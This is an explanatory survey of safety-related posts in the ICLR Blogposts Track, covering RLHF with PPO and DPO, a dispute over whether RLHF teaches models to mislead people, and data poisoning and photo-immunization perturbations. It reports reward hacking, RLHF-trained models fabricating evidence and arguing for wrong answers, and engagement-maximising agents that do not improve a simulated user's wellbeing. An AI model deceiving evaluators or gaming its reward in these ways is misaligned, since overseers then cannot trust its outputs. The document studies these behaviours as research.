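# Alignment, robustness and AI safety in the ICLR Blogposts Track, 2022–2026

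## The track, its rules and the safety-related posts it accepted

The Blogposts Track is the peer-reviewed venue for blog posts at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading artificial intelligence conference. ICLR focuses on representation learning, "more commonly known as deep learning" (ELLIS, 2025). The track has run every year since 2022. Many of its posts explain, rerun or dispute other people's published research. A minority concern AI safety: how developers train models to behave as people want, how attackers make models fail, and what harm models do.

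Five researchers from Microsoft, DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, proposed the track. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues argued that machine learning was going through reproducibility and reviewing crises. Places at the main conferences are scarce and reviewers' verdicts are noisy, so researchers have an incentive to oversell their results. The growing number of papers also makes it harder to keep up.

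Blog posts looked like a partial remedy, because an author can discuss a paper's limitations more openly in a post than in a formal article. But researchers got little credit for writing them, and most of the well-known blogs belonged to established scientists or to companies with teams of designers and writers. A conference's approval would change that. The organisers' model was Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians who wrote textbooks on the foundations of their subject. The organisers hoped that posts would document the pitfalls and "tricks" that papers leave out, and together serve as a quicker, crowd-sourced version of the "test of time" awards that conferences give to older papers.

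The ML Retrospectives workshops already let researchers reflect on their own earlier papers. Bubeck and colleagues wanted researchers to write about other people's papers, and barred them from writing about their own work or work from their own institution.

The proposal cites little evidence for its diagnosis. Its bibliography covers conference reviewing, science blogging and Bourbaki, but includes no work that measures how often published machine learning results fail to hold up. ICLR's description of the 2026 track still opens with the same two crises.

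### From submission to poster

In 2022 an author made a private copy of the track's public code repository and wrote the post inside it in Markdown, a plain-text format. The author then removed all names and uploaded the copy to OpenReview, ICLR's reviewing website. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. After acceptance the author restored the names and sent a pull request, a formal proposal to merge a change into a shared repository. The organisers merged the post, and it appeared on the track's website.

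Reviewers judged posts on clarity, new theoretical or practical insight, and any reproduction or extension of experiments. Bubeck and colleagues also wanted reviewers to give higher marks to posts that reused less of the original paper. They thought there was little risk of someone using a post to attack a rival in bad faith, since posts are public and the attacker would lose credibility.

In the first edition, ICLR also let the original paper's authors comment on OpenReview during review, though not as official reviewers. They could point out an answer that the blogger had missed, for example in an appendix. The calls for 2023 to 2026 contain no such provision, so when a post from those years accuses a paper of serious errors, readers cannot assume that the paper's authors had a chance to reply before publication.

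Many of the 2022 posts needed rework after they went live, so in 2023 the organisers moved the pull request to the start of the process. Under ICLR's 2023 *Call for blogposts*, authors submitted an anonymised post to a public staging site, where reviewers read it. Reviewers were not to look at the file history, which could reveal the author's name. The organisers acknowledged that this was not fully anonymous and compared it to the common practice of reviewing a paper that is already public as a preprint. They suggested that authors who wanted more protection create a new GitHub account.

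*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, one of the track's best-known safety posts, appeared on Hugging Face's blog in October 2023. The track's 2024 edition, for which submissions were due that December, accepted a post of the same title. A reviewer who followed the field could easily have known who wrote it.

Under the 2026 instructions, in ICLR's *A more open process*, a submission still starts with a pull request. This triggers an automatic build of the page, and a link to the result appears in the comments. Writers whose posts are accepted can also present a poster at the conference. The track already had a poster session in 2023, and in 2024 most of the posts were presented in Vienna. ICLR's *Blog Track Session 4* that year had three posters, including the RLHF post by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra.

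### How the call widened

A post in 2022 had to discuss a paper published at ICLR, preferably in the previous year. It could include opinions and even philosophical questions about the paper's techniques, results or ideas, but not a value judgment on the paper. Its writers also had to declare that they had no conflict of interest, meaning that they had not worked with the paper's authors in the past three years and did not currently share an institution with them.

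The 2023 edition still restricted posts to ICLR papers but lifted the ban on conflicts of interest. ICLR (2023) asked authors only to report a conflict and reviewers to decide whether the post was "sufficiently critical and objective". Within a year the organisers had gone from ruling out value judgments to requiring some posts to be critical.

ICLR's 2024 call opened the track to posts about papers from any top-tier venue, such as NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. It also let authors write about their own papers if they declared it, and excluded only posts that "purely" advertise past work. ICLR's *Call for blog posts*, on the track's own website, was stricter and lacked both the word "purely" and the permission to write about one's own papers. Under either version, a declared conflict no longer kept a post out, so from 2023 onwards it is worth checking who wrote a post and whose work it praises or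 criticises.

The largest change came with ICLR's 2025 call, which no longer required a post to be about a published paper at all. It invited five kinds of post:

- reviews of past work, including its shortcomings
- new perspectives on existing concepts or techniques
- discussions of issues such as reproducibility
- analyses of the societal implications of AI
- research ideas that the author tried and that did not work out

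ICLR's 2026 call repeats the five and adds that the organisers will not consider "politically motivated blogposts". This exclusion also appears on the track's own 2025 page, ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*, but not in the 2025 call on the conference's website. The organisers did not define "politically motivated", but posts can evidently be about politics, since the 2025 edition includes *LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy*.

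That post is one of several on opinion or policy in the 2025 edition, which fits the new rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* discusses how much evidence regulators should demand before they act. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* is an appeal to a whole research community. Neither is about a single published paper, so the rules of 2022 and 2023 would probably have excluded both.

Still, timing alone does not prove that the rules were the cause. The edition more than doubled in size between 2024 and 2025, which would bring in more posts of every kind. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers also had more reason to write about the social effects of language models, whatever the call allowed. The 2026 edition also counts against a simple causal link, because it had the same five categories and was larger still, yet its programme has no post on regulation. The wider call allowed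 such posts, but their number in a given year depended on what people chose to write.

### Terms that recur in the posts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on human preferences. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People cannot rate every answer, so developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons to score answers. Early RLHF systems then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model towards higher scores. *Delve into PPO* describes the same roles for reward models and PPO.

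An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that is meant to make a model err. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) describes barely perceivable changes that lead to wrong predictions with high confidence. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

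A reproduction reruns a published experiment, or re-analyses its code and data, to see whether the result holds. Two posts from the first edition are reproductions. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) goes through the revision history of OpenAI's official code to establish what reproducing PPO would mean. *PPLM Revisited* (2022) tests a method for steering the text that a language model writes.

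### The safety-related posts, by edition

The number of safety posts in the track depends on how broadly safety is defined. A strict count includes posts whose subject is a safety method, an attack or defence, fairness, or harmful behaviour. Training on human preferences counts here as a safety method, and regulation of AI risks falls under harmful behaviour. A broad count adds posts on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation (the study of how to measure what models do).

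The track has grown considerably. ICLR (2024) reports 20 accepted posts from over 60 submissions for the first edition and 22 accepted posts for the third. The 2023 list has 11. For 2025, the organisers announced that they had accepted 48 of 96 submissions, which is half, compared with at most a third in the first edition. ICLR's index of the 2025 posts has only 47 entries. For 2026, ICLR's conference programme lists 58 posts, while the track's own index, ICLR (2026), lists 56 and lacks *Generative AI Archaeology* and *Discretisation invariance*.

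| Edition | Accepted | Training and alignment | Attacks, defences and privacy | Behaviour, fairness and policy | Added by the broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (titles incomplete) | 20 | *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* | – | *PPLM Revisited* | – |
| 2023 | 11 | – | *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* | – | *Thinking Like Transformers*; *Practical Applications of Bsuite For Reinforcement Learning* |
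| 2024 (titles incomplete) | 22 | *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 48 announced, 47 in the index | – | *Do not write that jailbreak paper*; *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*; *SPD Attack*; *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* | *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*; *LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy*; *"I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF"* | *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*; *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*; *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*; *In Search of the Engram in LLMs*; *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*; *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*; *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*; *Understanding Model Calibration*; *Flaws of ImageNet* |
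| 2026 | 58 in the programme, 56 in the index | *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*; *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*; *Budget Alignment* | *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*; *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*; *Generative AI Archaeology* | *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*; *An Overview of Subliminal Learning* | *How To Open the Black Box*; *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*; *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*; *Why AI Evaluations Need Statistical Rigor*; *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*; *Ready For General Agents?*; *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*; *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* |

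The title lists for 2022 and 2024 are partial, so an empty cell in those rows does not mean that no such post exists. The two posts in the 2022 row fail the strict test. PPO is a general learning algorithm and the 2022 post treats it as one, but RLHF later relied on it. The two broad entries for 2023 are included based on their titles.

On the strict count, safety posts make up 7 of the 47 indexed posts in 2025 and 8 of the 58 in 2026, about one in seven in both years. The broad count is 16 in each year, roughly a third of the 2025 posts and a little over a quarter of the 2026 posts. So the number of safety posts rose mostly because the track grew. In 2023, only one of the 11 posts meets the strict definition, which is too few to show a trend.

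Several posts could be classified differently. *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* starts from a technique that makes models comply with malicious instructions, but it is not in the strict count because most of its experiments concern other behaviour. *Budget Alignment* is about making a model reason in the user's own language, and it is in the strict count because it presents this partly as an aid to human oversight. Reclassifying both would change the total for each post's year by one.

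Authors could also change a post between the conference programme and the final website. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* was listed in the programme as *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence*. *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* changed in more than its title. In the programme's abstract, attacked inputs lie in unusually stable regions of a model's early layers, but in the website's version they lie in unstable regions of a late layer.

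## Training on human preferences: RLHF, PPO and DPO

In 2024, the track published one post on how to get RLHF to work with PPO and another arguing that RLHF does not need PPO. A 2026 post disputes a published finding that RLHF makes models better at misleading people.

### The pipeline

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on answers written by people. The reward model $r$, which learns from annotators' comparisons, is typically a copy of that model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

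$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that annotators will choose the higher-scoring one. The probability is about 73% for a gap of 1 and 50% for a gap of 0. It depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

In the last stage the developers train the language model itself (the "policy", written $\pi$) to maximise

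$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the starting model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. In *RLHF without RL* (2024), Panchenko explains that developers need this penalty because the reward model was trained on a very limited set of answers, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike them.

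PPO does the maximising. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers that did better than expected. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

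The advantage $A$ measures how much better the result was than a second network, the value model, had predicted. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability stops increasing the objective once the probability passes 1.2 times its value before the round of updates. This clipping keeps each round of updates small, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model.

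### Reproducing OpenAI's code

These formulas leave many implementation details unspecified. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, by Huang, Liu and von Werra, is a checklist in the spirit of *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, which Huang wrote with four others. The newer post covers the code OpenAI released with its 2019 RLHF paper.

They reproduced two of OpenAI's tasks, in which a model continues a piece of text and the reward favours either positive sentiment or descriptive writing. For comparison, they also ran the original code, which worked only on one expensive type of cloud machine. In the version on Hugging Face's blog, they describe the two sets of learning curves as "nearly identical", but they support this with a graph and no numerical measure of the match. Part of OpenAI's data had become corrupted or gone missing, so they used similar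 public datasets. The graph is good evidence that the new code behaves like the old code, but weaker evidence that it would reproduce the results published in 2019.

Several of the details concern the scale of the reward. Because the reward model's loss depends only on gaps between scores, the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI's code has the starting model answer a sample of prompts and measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores. It then multiplies every score by a gain of $1/s$ and adds a bias of $-\mu/s$, so that the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 4, the gain is 0.25 and the bias −0.5, and a raw score of 6 becomes 1. Huang and his co-authors did not test what happens without this step, but it matters for the KL penalty. If scores were spread four times as widely, the same $\beta$ would restrain the policy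 only a quarter as much.

In these tasks, the code looks for a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens of an answer and cuts the text there. If there is none, the code replaces the reward model's score with −1. Because the rewards are normalised, this is one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and OpenAI's code divides the logits by a temperature before it picks a token. The code also divides by the same temperature when it calculates probabilities for training, so that they match the probabilities that produced the text. When Huang and his co-authors left out this second division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

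The best-measured effect came from Adam, the standard rule for turning gradients into parameter updates. Adam has a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero, and the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries apply it differently. With the same setting, PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. After two epochs on the same recorded data, PyTorch's version had moved the policy about six times as far, measured by approximate KL divergence, and clipping took effect 4.4 times as often. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about equally well with either version. With the much larger GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence reached 17.5 in one run, when the target was 6.

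The post also mistakenly adds the KL penalty to the reward model's score instead of subtracting it, so anyone who copied its example would reward the policy for drifting away from the original model. In the example, the policy's log-probabilities for three tokens have changed by −0.3315, −0.0426 and +0.6351, which sum to 0.261, and the reward model's score is 0.4. With OpenAI's initial $\beta$ of 0.15, the penalty is about 0.039, so the total reward should be about 0.361.

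Huang and his co-authors did not reproduce OpenAI's summarisation results. One training run took almost four days, or roughly $3,000 at the machine's hourly price, and training was brittle. A larger team from Hugging Face, Mila and Fuxi AI Lab took up summarisation in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They worked from a later OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts (the "TL;DR" task) and trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each four times with different random seeds.

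The 2.8B and 6.9B models both outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model, but they are at least twice its size, so the comparison does not show that the new training procedure is better. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The judge may favor longer summaries, since PPO's win rate rose with summary length. Even so, the PPO models beat the models without RLHF at every length.

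Two of the 1B runs ended in reward hacking, which means scoring high on the training reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85. At the team's $\beta$ of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts only 4.25 points from the reward, and the reward model's scores more than offset this penalty. The runs therefore did well on the training objective, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries were long strings of words with no spaces between them. A weak reward model may partly explain this. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the 2.8B and 6.9B models.

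In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (ICLR 2026), Adorno, Moharir and Kandala trained agents to maximise engagement with a simulated lonely user. The agents gave immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state, though the simulation assumes from the start that repeated short-term comfort does cumulative harm.

### DPO: the same objective without the reinforcement learning

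PPO-based RLHF takes a lot of memory and compute because it keeps three or four models loaded and generates new text throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need a separate reward model or new text generated during training. Panchenko's post derives DPO in three steps.

1. *Write the reward in terms of the policy.* The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, the best policy is
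$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$
where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy is the starting model with high-reward answers made more likely. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives
$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

2. *Take the difference between two rewards.* Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the reward model's loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels.

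3. *Put the result into the reward model's loss.* With the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi_r$, the loss becomes
$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Panchenko's formula for the reward omits the $\beta$ in front of $\log Z(x)$, which is harmless because the term cancels. Two of the post's formulas for the reward model's loss also lack a minus sign, but the final DPO formula is correct.

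At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has moved the log-ratio to +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The gap is then $0.1 \times (2+1) = 0.3$, and the loss falls to about 0.554. The loss would be the same with log-ratios of −1 and −4, even though the preferred answer would then be less likely than at the start. In the summarisation experiments by Hugging Face and its partners, both log-ratios generally fell under DPO.

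Panchenko found the experiments in the original DPO paper too small to be very convincing and relied more on later models as evidence. One was the 70-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, whose developers reported stable training and better scores on open-ended tasks. They also reported longer answers and a significant drop in multilingual ability.

#### Is RLHF really online reinforcement learning?

Panchenko's answer is no, for two reasons. First, the reward is for a whole response, so there is no real sequence of decisions. Second, the policy learns nothing from outside, because it generates the text itself and the scores come from a reward model already fitted to old preferences. On this view, sampling new text adds no information, so it is unsurprising that supervised learning can replace it.

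The second reason depends on what "online" means. An algorithm is usually called online if it learns from data that the current policy has just produced. PPO learns this way, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, and the explainer *GRPO++* classes RLHF as online for that reason. Panchenko uses a stricter definition that requires new information from an external environment, and he is right under that definition about RLHF with a fixed reward model.

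Sampling is still useful because the policy's new answers show how the reward model scores text that no annotator saw, and training acts on those scores. That can go badly, as in the 1B runs that ended in unspaced text, but a method that never samples would not have found those answers. The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an objective, but not that they reach the same model from limited data. *The N+ Implementation Details* compares ordinary reward models with DPO models trained on the same comparisons in the same order. On validation data, DPO's implied rewards predicted human preferences less accurately than the ordinary reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

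#### The return of reinforcement learning

Panchenko expected DPO to last, and thought it might slow efforts to combine reinforcement learning with language models. The first expectation has held up fairly well. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO alongside Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025.

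Work on reinforcement learning did not slow down, however. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value model. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes the rush of interest that followed and points out that GRPO is closely related to PPO. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *GPG* that gains in reasoning "increasingly rely on" reinforcement learning.

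*From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO*, a 2026 post by Lan, uses the policy gradient theorem to relate the objectives of the newer algorithms to one another. The theorem states that raising the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward can increase expected reward. Another 2026 post, *JustRL*, reports that two 1.5B models, trained with a simple, fixed recipe and half the compute of more elaborate methods, averaged 54.5% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks.

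Much of this newer work replaces the reward model with a check that an answer is correct, for example in mathematics. Such a check supplies information that was not in any preference data. Panchenko had made an exception for settings with "an actual environment", such as tool use and robotics, so his reasoning is compatible with what happened, although he underestimated how soon the exception would matter.

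### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

The unspaced summaries fooled a reward model but would not have fooled a person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reward hacking can also fool people. They called the result "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") and contrasted it with earlier studies in which researchers had deliberately induced deception.

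One task was question answering, in which a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on general chatbot preferences. The other task was programming, in which the reward was for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

The human study covered 250 questions per task. For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run tests. Correctness barely rose after RLHF, but evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

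| Set-up in Wen and colleagues | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

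#### The alleged bugs

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that the original paper shows this happening in a normal RLHF pipeline. They had planned to build on its code, and became suspicious when the models they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

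They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the questions, and it answered no for 86–88% of examples. Neither reward model received the passage during PPO. So the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check the answer and could only reward how plausible the argument sounded. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable programs.

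Chandna and his co-authors also complain that the paper never mentions the missing information. This is only partly fair, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs to the question-answering reward models without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received a shortened version, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

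#### The rerun

They reran one of the three set-ups, question answering with the general reward model. With the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original paper it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The post's appendix instead reports a rise from 36% to 70%.

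A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. This contradicts the post's summary, which attributes the hacking "entirely" to the missing information. If that were the whole cause, removing it again should have brought the hacking back. The change of model or prompts must have played a part, and Chandna and his co-authors did not separate their effects. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while reward rises. Wen and colleagues' claim can hold even if accuracy stays flat, because people are still misled if their approval rises.

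An experiment in the original paper supports part of the criticism. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models directly for correct answers, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less often. The researchers took this as evidence that flaws in the reward cause the problem, but the result is equally consistent with the criticism that this particular reward was unusually flawed.

The rerun had no human evaluators, did not cover the task-specific reward model, and did not retrain the programming model. Each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days, which the team could barely afford. The original human study therefore still shows that, with the models Wen and colleagues trained, people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But there is doubt about how far this applies to RLHF done well, and for question answering the doubt is serious.

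#### The original authors' reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had put an earlier version of their post online in December 2025, with a reply from Wen and colleagues. In it, Wen and colleagues wrote that the flaws in their reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate imperfect human supervision, and that they had never prompted a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They said that withholding the passage simulated evaluators who have no time to check a long text. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software and among companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories.

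The reply is persuasive on intent, since a flawed reward is different from an instruction to deceive. It is less persuasive on realism, because the evaluators in the original study did have the passage, if only for three minutes, and the paper presents its training as "standard, innocuous practices" without discussing the cuts. The version of the post published in the track omits the reply and only briefly paraphrases the original authors' position.

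## Attacks, defences and privacy

Data poisoning is usually an attack on a model's developer. In 2020 and 2021, new privacy tools let ordinary people use it to try to stop face recognition companies from identifying them. A post in the 2023 track explains why this didn't work, and much of its reasoning also applies to later attempts to protect photos from AI editing.

### Altered photos against face recognition

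Companies copy photos from the web to train face recognition systems. Two free tools, Fawkes (July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021), let people make barely visible changes to their photos before posting them. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times in its first nine months.

A typical face recognition system uses a network called a feature extractor to turn each photo into a list of numbers. Photos of the same person should get similar numbers. To identify a new face, the system finds the stored photo with the closest numbers and returns the name attached to it. The tools change a photo so that its numbers no longer resemble those of the person's real face. A later, unaltered picture, for example from a security camera, then matches someone else's photos more closely. Users can't know which extractor a company uses, so the tools calculate the changes on publicly known extractors and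 rely on the effect carrying over to others.

The 2023 post *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* explains a paper that disputes the whole approach. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the company wins because it chooses its training method after users have posted their altered photos, which they can't change once the company has copies. If the company finds a method that defeats last year's alterations, it can train on last year's photos and ignore newer ones. Faces change slowly, so a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can recognise them at 30. An alteration therefore has to defeat every method invented in those years.

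#### The tests

The paper's main experiments used FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, the researchers "protected" all of one celebrity's training photos with a tool at its strongest setting, then counted how often the system misidentified that person in unaltered photos.

The researchers first considered a company that adapts to the tools. Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, including the company, so they altered the photos of half the celebrities and trained an extractor to recognise each person from both the original and altered photos. With an ordinary extractor, the error rate had been 55–77% for protected users and 8% for unprotected ones. After adaptive training, it was 5–8% for everyone.

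The researchers also trained a detector for altered photos and tested it on 25 celebrities. It caught 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. A company could use such a detector to discard protected photos. The post adds that the police could use it to single out people who had tried to hide.

The company's other option is to wait for better extractors. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it was designed to fool but failed against two newer ones, MagFace and a version of OpenAI's CLIP. LowKey fooled MagFace but not CLIP. The company would hardly have needed to wait in these cases, since MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey.

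CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best extractors on ordinary photos, which might deter a company from using it. The company can instead try MagFace first and use CLIP, which is more robust, only when MagFace finds no close match. In the paper's tests, this maintained or improved accuracy on ordinary photos.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention that a tool could possibly block adaptive training by using secret randomness for each user. Learning to undo one person's alterations might then not help with another's. Nobody had designed such a tool, and it would not stop a company from waiting.

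#### What to do instead

The paper concludes that "users' only hope" is legislation that restricts face recognition. The post agrees about the long run, but says that laws come slowly and differ too much between countries, so it also calls for a temporary technical fix. It doesn't propose one, and its summary says that no technical solution exists.

Poisoning can't solve the problem, but people might be able to protect themselves by altering their appearance in front of the camera. As the paper points out, this reverses the advantage, because the company has to commit to a system first and the person can then adapt to it. In practice, however, the person would need a disguise for every camera.

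### Protecting photos from AI editing

Image "immunization" uses similar alterations to make AI editing tools produce bad results. In *SPD Attack*, Badgujar, Singhal and Bhardwaj (2025) tried to do this with a single noise pattern for many photos.

An editor such as Stable Diffusion compresses a photo $x$ with an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, changes the compressed version to fit the user's instruction, and turns the result back into an image. PhotoGuard, an earlier method, calculates a small change for each photo that pushes its compressed version towards an unrelated target $z_{\text{targ}}$. The post's version looks for one change $\delta_u$ that does this on average over many photos:

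$$\delta_u=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. At each step, the algorithm averages the gradients over the training photos, adjusts the pattern to reduce the average distance to the target, and trims anything over the limit. Once the pattern exists, another photo can be protected by simply adding the pattern to it. The post applies the same idea to a second family of attacks, which distort the statistics of the compressed image.

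The experiments used 64 photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection, to calculate the pattern and another 36 to test it. *SPD Attack* reports the effect with measures such as SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Lower scores mean the protection disturbed the edit more.

| Instruction to the editor | SSIM with random noise | SSIM with the shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "make it like a watercolor painting" | 0.699 | 0.546 |
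| "apply sunset lighting" | 0.745 | 0.543 |
| "add some snow" | 0.724 | 0.520 |
| none | 0.825 | 0.570 |

These scores are for the 36 test photos. The scores for the 64 training photos were almost the same, so the pattern also works on photos it was not calculated for.

ICLR's abstract describes an extension "across various models and datasets", but every experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageNet. The results compare the shared pattern only with random noise, so they don't show how much less protection it gives than a separate pattern for each photo. The post also reports that the pattern transferred especially well at higher noise limits. The highest limit was 40/255, about 16% of the full brightness range, which is hard to call imperceptible.

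#### Does the second mover win again?

The owner of a photo has the same problem as a Fawkes user, because the protection is fixed when the photo goes online, before anyone tries to edit it. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protection methods, all designed against Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 2,100 editing tasks. Cleaning the photos first with a different kind of model removed most of the protection. It reduced FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, by 50–70% when edits of the protected photos were compared with the same edits of unprotected photos.

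Their results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Without cleaning, the protections disrupted Stable Diffusion 2.0 about as much as version 1.5, so upgrading within the same model family did not defeat them. Cleaning also didn't fully restore the photos. On version 1.5, FID after cleaning was still between 20 and 34, compared with 14 for unprotected photos that had only gone through ordinary compression.

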